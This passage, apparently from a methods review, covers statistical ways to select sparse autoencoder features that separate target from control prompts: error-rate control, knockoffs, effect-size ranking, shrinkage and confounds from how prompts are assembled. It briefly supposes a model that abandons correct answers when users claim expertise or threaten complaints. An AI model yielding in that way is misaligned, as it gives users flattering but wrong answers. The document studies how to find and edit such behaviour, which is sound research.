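| Judging someone who opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

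With $k = 1$, the method controls the ordinary FWER. Bonferroni's method selected 97 features in the first experiment and the same 3 in the second, so it lost few features by ignoring the correlations. Allowing up to four errors helped much more, raising the number of features selected in the second experiment from 3 to 17. At least 13 of those 17 should be real, with about 95% confidence.

Many of the selected features match what the original researchers had found by reading and coding the answers. In the first experiment, participants read that pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The share of answers with a feature for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much as the share in the researchers' own category for that explanation, which had risen by 37.8 percentage points. New findings included fewer mentions of the war in Ukraine and more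 mentions of greed. In the newspaper experiment, the three features selected with $k = 1$ were uninformative, and one of them fires on "a" or "an" before "result". The list included consumer spending and labor shortages only with $k = 5$.

In another experiment, 138 people wrote a company email, some with access to ChatGPT. The method selected 128 of 5,435 features with $k = 5$. Three of these respond to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", so there are fewer separate findings than selected features.

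A $k$-FWER list can also be used to limit the share of false positives. If the list has $R$ features, adding the next $q$ most significant ones gives at most $k - 1 + q$ false positives with 95% confidence. A researcher could add 13 features to the 162 in the first experiment and still be 95% confident that no more than 10% of the 175 were false. The same can't be said for the list of 17, since four false positives would be 24% of it. For someone about to edit a whole list, this limit is more useful than an FDR, because it controls how often the share of false positives is too high, not just the average share.

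The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the good results suggest. It applies in the limit of large samples, and the proof requires

$$\frac{k^8 B_n^2 \log^5(mn)}{n}$$

to approach zero, where $n$ is the number of texts and $B_n$, which is above 1, describes how extreme the data can be. For the first experiment, this quantity is over 1,000 even with $k = 1$, and about 400 million with $k = 5$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work, but the proof offers no assurance at this sample size.

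In simulations based on real SAE data, the method controlled the $k$-FWER in all but the smallest samples. Carlson also recommends a placebo check that assigns people to groups at random and counts the features the method selects, all of which are false positives. In the police experiment, $k$ could exceed 1,700 before the number of false positives became too high. An SAE researcher could run the same check by splitting the control prompts at random.

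The labels on the selected features are more doubtful than the selection. One language model writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which held-out texts activate the feature. Carlson counts a description as good if more than 75% of these predictions are correct. But if a feature is active on fewer than 25% of the held-out texts, its description would pass even if the second model always predicted "inactive".

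### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the FDR with Model-X knockoffs, which need no p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but carries no extra information about the label. Formally, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the label given the real features.

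The researcher fits one model to predict the label from the features and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar uses logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero, and scores each feature by

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ its knockoff's. If the feature is null, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of null features with scores above $t$. Let $n_-(t)$ be the number of features with scores of $-t$ or below, and $n_+(t)$ the number with scores of $t$ or above. The cut-off $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

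$$\frac{1 + n_-(t)}{n_+(t)} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the target FDR. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 0.1 requires at least ten selections.

"Null" has a narrower meaning here than in the tests above. A feature is null if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. If two features fire on nearly the same texts, each adds little once the other is known, so the method may select only one or neither. That helps when the goal is a short list of predictors, but suppressing a behavior may require editing every feature in a split group.

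The experiment used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and an SAE with 32,768 features at one of the model's layers. The texts were 4,096 film review sentences labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations reliably takes more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected 129 of them, with $\tau = 0.158$. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores of $-0.158$ or below.

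In the introduction, Enkhbayar claims FDR control with no assumption of normality, but the method does assume it. Model-X knockoffs require the joint distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximates as Gaussian. The third-ranked feature was active on 5.2% of the sentences, so its column is about 95% zeros. A Gaussian knockoff of that column is nonzero in almost every row and often negative. Swapping the two columns changes the joint distribution, so the proof of FDR control does not apply.

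The error rate may still be close to 10%. Of the 383 features the method rejected, 203 had positive scores and 180 had zero or negative scores, roughly the balance expected from null features. This is not a strong check, because some of the 383 may be real features with weak effects. The paper does not report a better test, which would generate artificial labels from a few known features and count how many other features the method selected.

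The Gaussian construction can also reduce power. The covariance between a feature and its knockoff is the feature's variance minus a constant $s$, which is the same for all 512 features and can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. If even one feature is nearly a linear combination of others, that eigenvalue is small and every knockoff is almost identical to its original. This makes it hard to distinguish a real feature from its knockoff.

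Any selection by score produces a gap between selected and rejected features, so the gap that Enkhbayar also presents as evidence does not show that the selection is genuine. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores, and the standardized difference between the groups (Cohen's $d$) was 1.79. If all the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, choosing the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 and a $d$ of about 2.7, which is higher than the reported $d$. The other supporting figure, 77.4% accuracy at classifying the reviews, was measured on the same sentences that the model was fitted to.

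The method does not support two of the paper's conclusions. The first is that the roughly 75% of features not selected are noise or spurious. A feature can also miss the cut-off because its effect is weak or because a similar feature already carries the information. The second is that features with strongly negative scores are "actively misleading". Half of all null features should have negative scores by chance, and the method relies on this to set its cut-off.

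The activity filter is legitimate because it ignores the labels, but it removed 98% of the dictionary, including most of the features an editor would want. The lowest average activation among the ten top-ranked features was 0.098. A feature that fires on 0.5% of sentences would have to average about 20 when active to match that, so the filter would remove most features specific to a rare behavior before the test began.

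All the results come from one random draw of the knockoffs. Ramdas notes that redrawing them can change which features pass, so a researcher should repeat the procedure and combine the lists. Enkhbayar did not ablate any of the 129 features, and acknowledges that being associated with the label does not show that a feature is causally important. The labels also describe the reviews, not what Pythia-70M did with them.

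## Effect size and prevalence as criteria for ranking features

Enkhbayar's activity filter kept the features with the highest average activation, a number that mixes how often a feature fires with how strongly. If $p$ is a feature's prevalence and $s$ is its average activation on the prompts where it fires, its mean over all prompts is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = P(f > 0)\;\mathbb{E}[f \mid f > 0] = p\,s,$$

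because the other prompts contribute zero. The same difference in means can therefore describe two very different features. Suppose the mean is 0.1 on control prompts and 0.2 on target prompts. One feature might fire on 10% of control prompts and 20% of target prompts, always at strength 1. Another might fire on 10% of both, at strength 1 on control prompts and 2 on target prompts. Ablating the second feature would disturb as many control prompts as target prompts, so an editor would do better to cap its activation at 1.

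The difference splits exactly into a part due to frequency and a part due to strength:

$$p_T s_T - p_C s_C = \bar s\,(p_T - p_C) + \bar p\,(s_T - s_C),$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar p$ are averages of the target and control values. Only the first term is nonzero for the first feature, and only the second term for the second.

### What each measure rewards

Biologists face the same choice when they look for marker genes, which distinguish one type of cell from others. Bioinformatics Core Shared Training's *Identifying Cluster Marker Genes* (2022) lists three kinds of effect size, based on average expression, on rank, and on the proportion of cells that express the gene. For features, the last of these is the prevalence difference, $p_T - p_C$. Two common measures use the mean activations $m_T$ and $m_C$:

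$$\text{log fold change} = \log_2 \frac{m_T + \epsilon}{m_C + \epsilon}, \qquad d = \frac{m_T - m_C}{\sqrt{(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_C^2)/2}}.$$

The log fold change goes up by one each time the ratio doubles, and the constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference in means by a typical standard deviation. The rank measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random target prompt has a higher activation than a random control prompt. The Wilcoxon test estimates this same quantity.

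In a hypothetical example, feature A fires on 90% of target prompts and 80% of control prompts, at strength 1. Feature B fires on 10% of target prompts and 0.1% of control prompts, at strength 20. Feature C fires on 60% of target prompts and 1% of control prompts, at strength 1.

| Measure | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence difference | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.59 | C |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.59 | B |
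| Ratio of mean activations | 1.1 | 100 | 60 | B |
| Log fold change with $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.08 | 1.56 | 0.66 | B |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.67 | C |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 | C |

Ranking by prevalence on target prompts alone would put A first, but no measure of difference does. A and B have nearly the same prevalence difference and AUC, even though A fires on most ordinary text and B fires almost only on target prompts.

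Feature B's strength of 20 does not affect its $d$. When a feature fires equally strongly in both sets, its strength multiplies both the difference in means and the standard deviation, so it cancels. $d$ and the AUC then depend only on prevalence, and both are low for rare features because most of their activations are zero. A feature that fires on 1% of target prompts and never on control prompts has an AUC of 0.505 and a $d$ of at most 0.14, however strongly it fires.

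The fold change has the opposite tendency, and its value for such a feature depends almost entirely on the constant. According to *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, two popular programs, Seurat and Scanpy, used 1 and one billionth respectively. If the feature fires at strength 1, a constant of 1 gives a log fold change of 0.014, and one billionth gives 23, far above B's 6.6. *scClustViz* proposes one over the number of cells instead, and *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* reports that Seurat version 5 does the same. With 1,000 prompts in place of cells, this constant gives 3.5. A constant of 1 also has no fixed meaning for SAEs, because the scale of their activations is more or less arbitrary.

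What an edit could achieve depends on prevalence in two ways. Zero-ablation changes nothing where a feature is inactive, so ablating B can affect at most 10% of the target prompts, against 60% for C and 90% for A. The prevalence ratio determines how precise the edit is. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts in actual use are target prompts, then among the prompts on which the feature fires,

$$\frac{\text{target prompts}}{\text{other prompts}} = \frac{p_T}{p_C} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

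When 1% of prompts are target prompts, they make up about 50% of the prompts that ablating B would affect, compared with 38% for C and 1% for A. Ablating C alone would remove the most of the behavior, but ablating B would do slightly less collateral damage for each target prompt it reaches. Ablating A would disturb ordinary text nearly every time.

### The volcano plot

A volcano plot shows effect size and statistical significance together. Each feature is a point, with its log fold change on the horizontal axis and $-\log_{10}$ of its corrected p-value on the vertical axis, so smaller p-values are higher. *From bench to bytes*, a guide to RNA-seq analysis, adds a horizontal line at a p-value of 0.05 and vertical lines at the smallest fold changes worth considering. Most genes lie near the bottom center, and those with large and significant changes are in the top corners.

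With 1,000 prompts in each set, all three example features would be well above the horizontal line. A's p-value would be below 0.00001 even after a Bonferroni correction for 16,000 tests, but A would be almost at the center because its ratio is close to 1. B would be furthest to the right, and C would be highest because it fires on many more prompts. If the horizontal axis showed the prevalence difference instead, A and B would be at nearly the same horizontal position.

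The guide also describes the MA plot, which shows log fold change against average expression. Using average prevalence instead of average expression would show whether a dictionary's largest ratios come mainly from features that rarely fire.

### Shrinking ratios that rest on a few firings

Rare features often have extreme ratios of target to control firing rates by chance. If a rare feature fires on $k_T$ target prompts and $k_C$ of an equal number of control prompts, the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/k_T + 1/k_C}$. With 200 target firings and 100 control firings, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.6 to 2.5. With 2 target firings and 1 control firing, it is roughly 0.2 to 22.

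The largest ratios in a dictionary may be mostly noise. Suppose that 10,000 features each fire on 0.5% of prompts regardless of the label, and a researcher has 300 target prompts and 300 control prompts. About 4% of these features will fire on at least three target prompts and no control prompts, so roughly 400 useless features will have infinite ratios and rank at the top. Prevalence differences are much less vulnerable to this, because a feature that fires on three of 300 target prompts can't have a difference above one percentage point.

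Love and colleagues showed how unstable such rankings are in genomics. They split samples from two mouse strains in half and ranked the genes by fold change in each half. The two top-100 lists shared only 21 genes. Ranking by shrunken fold changes raised the overlap to 81.

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards zero, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. If the true log fold changes follow a normal distribution around zero with variance $v$, and $\hat\beta$ is one feature's estimate with standard error $\text{se}$, the shrunken estimate is

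$$\tilde\beta = \frac{v}{v + \text{se}^2}\,\hat\beta.$$

DESeq2 uses a normal distribution and estimates its width from all the genes. Love and colleagues prefer this to a larger stabilizing constant, which corrects for low counts but doesn't account for sample size or how much a gene varies between samples.

However, a normal distribution makes very large effects almost impossible, so this method also shrinks large differences that are real. Zhu, Ibrahim and Love (2018), in *Heavy-tailed prior distributions for sequence count data*, introduced apeglm, a program that replaces the normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which allows occasional very large values. The table shows both distributions, each with a scale of 1, applied to four features measured on two sets of 1,000 prompts, assuming normal errors in the log ratios.

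| Feature | Firings on target and control prompts | Raw ratio | Shrunk with a normal distribution | Shrunk with a Cauchy distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 and 1 | 8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| E | 400 and 100 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| B | 100 and 1 | 100 | 4.4 | 62 |
| C | 600 and 10 | 60 | 30 | 57 |

Both distributions move E above D, whose ratio is based on nine firings. But the normal distribution also cuts B's ratio from 100 to 4.4, although a split of 100 to 1 is overwhelming evidence of a large difference. An editor wants to find selective features like B, so the Cauchy distribution is the better choice. *Fast effect size shrinkage software for beta-binomial models of allelic imbalance* extends the apeglm method to proportions that vary between samples, so it would suit data on the share of a prompt's tokens on which a feature fires.

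Another program, ashr, needs only an estimate and a standard error for each feature, so it works with any of the measures above that have one. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, assumes that the true effects have a single peak at zero, and models them as

$$g = \pi_0\,\delta_0 + \sum_k \pi_k\,N(0, \sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\delta_0$ represents effects of exactly zero, the $\sigma_k$ are fixed widths ranging from very small to very large, and the program estimates the weights $\pi$ from all the features together. It also reports a local false sign rate, the probability of being wrong about the direction of a difference. If an effect has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being zero and a 2% chance of being positive, the rate for calling it negative is 5%. This rate is useful because an editor wants to suppress features that are more active on target prompts, not less.

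By default, ashr assumes that an effect's size is unrelated to its standard error. Stephens acknowledges that this assumption can fail for genes, and it probably fails for features too. Features for narrow topics fire rarely, which makes their estimated ratios imprecise, and their true ratios may also be unusually large. If so, the default would shrink the estimates too much. An alternative setting assumes that less precise effects tend to be larger, but it ranks features in the same order as their p-values.

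### Testing against a minimum effect

Shrinkage improves the ranking but does not set a cut-off. To set one, many researchers require both a small p-value and a large estimated fold change. McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, call this ad hoc, because the p-value only tests whether the effect is zero and the fold-change cut-off ignores the uncertainty of the estimate. Chen and colleagues add that combining the two criteria tends to favor genes with low expression and can fail to control the false discovery rate.

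McCarthy and Smyth's method, TREAT, tests whether the true effect is larger than a minimum $\tau$. For an estimate above the minimum, the p-value is

$$P\!\left(t > \frac{|\hat\beta| - \tau}{\text{se}}\right) + P\!\left(t > \frac{|\hat\beta| + \tau}{\text{se}}\right),$$

where $t$ follows a t-distribution. With $\tau = 0$ this is the ordinary two-sided test.

The method helps prevent trivial differences from becoming significant in very large prompt sets. The feature in the earlier example is active on 54% of target prompts and 50% of control prompts, with 8,900 prompts per set. When tested against a minimum difference of three percentage points, it has a p-value of 0.09. But a feature that doubles from 1% to 2% could never pass that test, because the difference is only one point. If the minimum is instead a ratio of 1.5, the common feature fails and the rare one has a p-value of about 0.01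 before correction. The researcher therefore has to decide whether differences or ratios matter before choosing $\tau$.

In McCarthy and Smyth's simulations of 15,000 genes, about 4% had a true fold change above 1.5. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked one of these genes above one of the others. TREAT and raw fold change both scored 0.997 to three decimal places, while the ordinary t-test scored 0.953. TREAT's advantage over raw fold change was tiny, but the simulations did not include the rare firings that make feature ratios so unstable.

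*Topconfects* turns the test into a ranking by finding, for each gene, the largest effect threshold that it significantly exceeds. Applied without correction to the example features, with 1,000 prompts per set, this method gives ratios of about 36 for C and 19 for B. C moves ahead of B because B's ratio of 100 depends on its firing on a single control prompt.

A researcher may also want to show that a feature does not differ much, for instance before ruling it out. DESeq2 offers a reversed test for this, in which the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as a threshold. Love and colleagues note that the test cannot reject this hypothesis for a gene with very few counts, even when the gene's estimated change is zero. The same would be true of a feature that rarely fires.

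### Behaviors with several triggers

These methods score features one at a time, so they can miss a behavior with several causes. Suppose a model abandons correct answers for ten unrelated reasons, such as a user's claim to be an expert or a threat to complain. Each reason has its own feature, which fires on a different tenth of the target prompts and on 0.1% of control prompts, as B does. Ablating all ten features would affect every target prompt and at most 1% of control prompts. Ablating C would affect as many control prompts but only 60% of the target prompts.

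A ranking by prevalence difference could easily exclude all ten. Each scores 0.099, so 20 features for style or formatting that are ten percentage points more common in the target set would fill a top-20 list. A better measure of what feature $i$ adds to a set $S$ of features already chosen is its additional coverage,

$$P_T\bigl(f_i > 0 \ \text{and}\ f_j = 0 \ \text{for every } j \in S\bigr),$$

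the share of target prompts on which it fires and none of the others does. If B fires only on prompts where C also fires, it adds nothing. If it fires only on the rest, adding it raises coverage from 60% to 70%. When the triggers are known, a researcher can also compute prevalence separately for each one, and B would then score 100% on its own trigger.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show what a ranking by prevalence does well. They compare datasets by running every text through one language model and its SAE, and recording which features are active on each text. They then rank features by

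$$p_i^{\text{target}} - \max_{j}\, p_i^{(j)},$$

where $j$ runs over the other datasets. Subtracting the maximum means that a feature ranks highly only if it is rarer in every comparison set. An editor could use the same formula with several control sets, such as general biology and everyday conversation.

One experiment compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other models. A language model summarized the top features into hypotheses, and each hypothesis was then checked against every answer. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the others. Across the study's comparisons, this approach found larger differences than asking language models to compare the texts directly, and used two to eight times fewer tokens. Favoring common differences is an advantage when the goal is to describe a dataset.

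Finding narrow triggers requires a different method. Jiang and colleagues looked for unexpected correlations in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that specially formatted math prompts led the model to write "I hope it is correct". They measured the correlation between two features with normalized pointwise mutual information, which is highest when both occur in exactly the same texts, even if there are few such texts. In a test, they used it to recover patterns planted in 10 texts among 990 others, where prevalence would have differed by only about one percentage point.

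### Features that miss similar texts

A feature that seems to match a trigger may not fire every time the trigger appears. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features fire. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate the feature and asked for 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

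Most features in a million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored well on sensitivity, but of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check the quality of the new texts used to measure sensitivity, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's original examples. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

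Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs. A larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a rare trigger, but that feature may be less reliable. Choosing common features would not help, since sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06).

These averages may overstate the sensitivity of the features an editor needs. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs. But some low scores may be artifacts. For three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero, the new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, which may have given the model too little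 context.

Measuring a feature's prevalence on a fresh set of prompts containing the trigger shows how often it fails to fire, which its description and most active examples do not show. If it fires on 85% of the prompts, ablating it leaves the model's behavior on the other 15% unchanged.

### Strength or prevalence

The main argument for favoring strength is that ablation subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$, so a stronger activation means a larger change. If the directions of B and C have equal length, ablating B where it fires moves the model's activations 20 times as far as ablating C. Prevalence also counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one, so it misses features that differ between the two prompt sets only in strength. For example, the second feature at the start of this section fires on 10% of both sets but twice as strongly on target prompts, and its prevalence difference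 is zero. In the experiment by Muhamed and colleagues, selecting by squared activation removed somewhat more hazardous knowledge than selecting by frequency, which gives some support for favoring strength.

One reason to rank features by prevalence is that zero-ablating a feature can only help on prompts where it fires. Prevalence also does not depend on an SAE's scale, and a few extreme activations cannot distort it. Carlson and Jiang et al. both record only whether a feature is active. Activation strength is an unreliable guide to a feature's influence, as the Kobe Bryant example from Templeton et al. showed.

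One compromise is to count a feature as active only above a minimum strength. With a minimum of 1.5, the feature that differed only in strength would be active on 10% of target prompts and no control prompts, if its activations were close to their averages. Each feature needs its own minimum, because an activation of 1.5 may be high for one feature and low for another.

The better criterion also depends on the edit. Activation strength matters most for zero-ablation, because it removes whatever activation is present. Clamping a feature to a large negative value makes nearly the same change wherever the feature fires, so prevalence matters more. Steering at every token acts even where the feature is inactive, so neither prevalence nor strength limits how much ordinary text the edit disturbs.

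## Spurious differences caused by how the prompts were assembled

All of these rankings score a feature higher for any difference between the target and control prompts, including differences unrelated to the behavior. Genomics has the same problem with batch effects, which come from how or where a laboratory processed its samples. In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in expression between people of European and Asian descent. Akey and colleagues pointed out that the laboratory had processed the two groups' samples largely on different dates. Comparing samples from a single population processed on two different dates turned up more differences than comparing the two populations. Many of the 1,097 differences may still be real, but researchers can't tell which ones from these data.

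Target and control prompts can differ in source, topic, template, length, wording and author as well as in the unwanted behavior, and these differences can also change which features are active. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding irrelevant context to a prompt or wrapping it in a different format changed the set of active features more than stray punctuation or swapped words did. If the target prompts use one template and the control prompts another, many features will differ for that reason alone.

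### Hazardous papers and ordinary text

Farrell and colleagues' 1% rule compares papers on hazardous biology with Wikipedia articles. The two sets differ in subject and genre as well as in how dangerous they are. A feature for phrases like "these results suggest" could easily be active on 3% of tokens in the papers and under 1% in Wikipedia. It would then pass the filter, and suppressing it would damage the model's scientific writing on every subject.

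Using harmless biology papers as the control set, as Khoriaty and colleagues did, removes much of this difference. Ashuach and colleagues took both of their biology sets from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and stripped out headers, citations and image links. But only the target abstracts focus on virology, so the comparison can't distinguish a feature for making viruses more dangerous from a feature for viruses in general. To distinguish them, the control set would need plenty of harmless virology.

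The benchmark's cybersecurity texts have a more obvious problem. The target set came from searching the code-hosting site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass", and the control set came from searching it for phrases such as "data structures". Features that respond to the search phrases will activate differently on the two sets even if they have nothing to do with hacking skill.

Features that seem to represent something more abstract may also be responding to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ between step-by-step reasoning and general web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text made 45% to 90% of the features more active, depending on the combination.

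Those percentages are somewhat high because they include small shifts and count the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In three of the six models, 23% to 66% of features had a large shift ($d$ of at least 0.8). Ma and colleagues also had a language model examine 248 of the remaining features. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated them, paraphrased reasoning until they stopped firing, and classified none of them as genuine reasoning features. This is weaker evidence because a determined search for exceptions would probably disqualify many useful features too.

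### "The keys" in the GPT-2 audit

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a confound in their study of GPT-2's failures and tested how extensive it was. The feature most strongly associated with failure, which responds to the word "keys", had a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. They initially attributed the failures to the word activating the concept of cryptographic keys, which then interfered with choosing the right name.

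The model failed on nearly all of the 45 prompts with "the keys" but on few of the others. The feature was active on 45 prompts, apparently the same ones, so it adds little information about failure beyond whether the prompt contains "the keys". It predicted failure with an AUC of 0.839, while a rule that only checks for "the keys" would have an AUC of 0.838.

The other top features probably respond to the same word. A feature that fires equally strongly on every "keys" prompt and nowhere else would have a $d$ of 2.91 and be about 55 times as active on failures as on successes. The ten strongest features had $d$ values of 2.66 to 2.93 and ratios of roughly 43 to 77.

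The researchers tested the initial explanation by ablating the strongest feature at every token. If that feature had caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen. It fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two, and accuracy on the other prompts did not change. This rules out only the simplest causal explanation, because other features active on the same word might still be enough to cause the failures, or the damage might happen in an earlier layer.

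A classifier trained on the model's 768 raw activations predicted failure with an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the 100 strongest SAE features. The SAE made the signal easier to interpret but did not improve the prediction.

In repeats of the study with other random seeds, the top-ranked feature was always one of the five strongest from the original run. Every run used the same eight objects, so new seeds could change the order of the "keys" features but not remove the confound.

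Finally, the researchers dropped the "keys" prompts and tested again. Only 5 features passed, down from 146, and the largest $d$ was 1.40. The word may not explain all of the other 141, because the test also lost much of its power with only 19 failures left. They based the degrees of freedom on the smaller group, so the $t$-statistic needed to pass rose from about 5.3 to 6.9. The effect sizes are also inconclusive. In the smaller set, 31 features had a $d$ above 0.8 in one direction or the other, but a feature that fired on a single failed prompt and nowhere else would have a $d$ of 0.86.

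Holm's correction worked as intended here, but corrections for multiple testing guard against differences that arise by chance, and the difference between the "keys" prompts and the rest came from a confound, which no such correction can remove. More prompts from the same generator would only have made the p-values smaller.

### When behavior and source coincide

In the GPT-2 study, the model sometimes succeeded with "the keys" and sometimes failed without it, so success could be partly separated from the presence of that phrase. When all the hazardous texts are papers and all the harmless ones are encyclopedia articles, hazard can't be separated from format in this way. The table shows four explanations for a feature that is active on 50% of the papers and 20% of the articles, and what each predicts for texts the researcher doesn't have.

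| Explanation of the 30-point difference | Hazardous papers | Harmless articles | Harmless papers (missing) | Hazardous articles (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard adds 30 points | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Being a paper adds 30 points | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Each adds 15 points | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Being a paper adds 40 points, hazard subtracts 10 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

All four explanations fit the existing texts perfectly. In genomics, *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* (Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues, 2016) writes the measured difference as the treatment difference plus the batch difference, $(T_1 - T_2) + (B_1 - B_2)$. More papers and articles of the kinds already collected would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not separate its two parts. Telling the explanations apart requires collecting some of the missing texts, and harmless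 papers are the obvious choice.

Partial overlap can be nearly as misleading if nobody checks for it. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, combined scans of 5,814 mouse skulls from 23 studies and trained a neural network to distinguish mutants from controls. The network was right 87.2% of the time, while a classifier given only each skull's study of origin was right 87.4% of the time. Most of the controls came from studies with no mutants. The network misclassified 4% of these controls as mutants, compared with 68% of the controls from studies that also contributed mutants.

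A researcher can check for spurious differences between two sets of prompts in two ways. One is to try to predict which set a prompt belongs to from its source, template and length alone. The other is to measure how well the selected features separate the sets within each source. If the features separate the sets well overall but poorly within sources, they mostly reflect where the prompts came from.

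### Matched pairs and repeated completions

The most reliable remedy is to write the prompts so that the sets differ only in the property being studied. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for subject–verb agreement, with 32,000 prompts built from ten templates. In a sentence beginning "The dog near the tree", changing "dog" to "dogs" changes the correct verb, while changing "tree" to "trees" does not. A feature for plural nouns would respond to both changes, but a feature for the subject's number would respond only to the first. The prompts in each comparison have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions.

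Paired prompts also require a different test, McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which exactly one member activates the feature. Pairs in which both or neither do so contain no evidence of a difference in prevalence. If the feature fires only on the target member in 20 pairs and only on the control member in 2, the p-value is the chance of a split at least that uneven in 22 coin tosses, about 0.0001. To pass a Bonferroni cut-off for 24,576 features, a feature needs at least 20 pairs in which it fires on only one member, even if it is the target member every time or the control member every time.

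Wording is harder to match when the subject is more abstract. To test features for reasoning relations, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a language model to write new target passages and controls. The target passages keep the relation, the broad topic and the length but avoid every known cue word. The controls use those cue words in ordinary content. A feature that only detects the words should activate on the controls but not on the target passages.

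For a behavior that appears in only some of the model's answers, the simplest way to match examples is to take them from the same prompt. The researcher samples, say, 20 completions of each prompt, grades them, and compares those with the behavior to those without it. OpenAI researchers have used paired completions in this way. Completions of the same prompt share its topic, template and author. Activations on the prompt's tokens are also identical, so the comparison must use the generated tokens, where length and wording can still differ. If a model that gives in to a user usually begins with an apology, features for apologizing will stand out even if they only reflect that the model was already going to give in.

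### Adjusting for source in the analysis

When the prompts already exist, a researcher can compare target and control prompts within each source and combine the results. Statisticians call this blocking. In a permutation test, blocking means shuffling labels only among prompts from the same source. If each object in the GPT-2 prompts were treated as a block, the cryptographic keys feature would be active on 42 failures in every shuffle, as in the real data, so its difference in prevalence would have a p-value of 1.

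A regression can do the same. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give the standard model, which for one feature is

$$z_{ijr} = \alpha + \beta_j + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ijr}.$$

Here $z_{ijr}$ is the feature's activation on prompt $r$ from source $i$ in set $j$ (target or control). The term $\gamma_i$ absorbs whatever raises or lowers the feature across a whole source, and the difference between the two $\beta$ values is the adjusted effect. For a sparse feature, the same terms can go into a logistic regression on whether the feature fires:

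$$\operatorname{logit} P(z_{ijr} > 0) = \alpha + \beta_j + \gamma_i.$$

The adjustment reduces the amount of useful data when the sets are unevenly spread over the sources. If source $i$ has $n_{iT}$ target prompts and $n_{iC}$ control prompts, the variance of the adjusted difference is $\sigma^2/\nu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors and

$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iT} + 1/n_{iC}}.$$

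The table applies this to 100 target and 100 control prompts from two sources. The last column gives the size of a perfectly balanced collection that would be equally informative.

| Target and control prompts from source 1 | Target and control prompts from source 2 | Equivalent number of balanced prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 200 |
| 75 and 25 | 25 and 75 | 150 |
| 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 | 72 |
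| 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 |

In the last row, no source contains both kinds of prompt, so the regression has nothing to compare.

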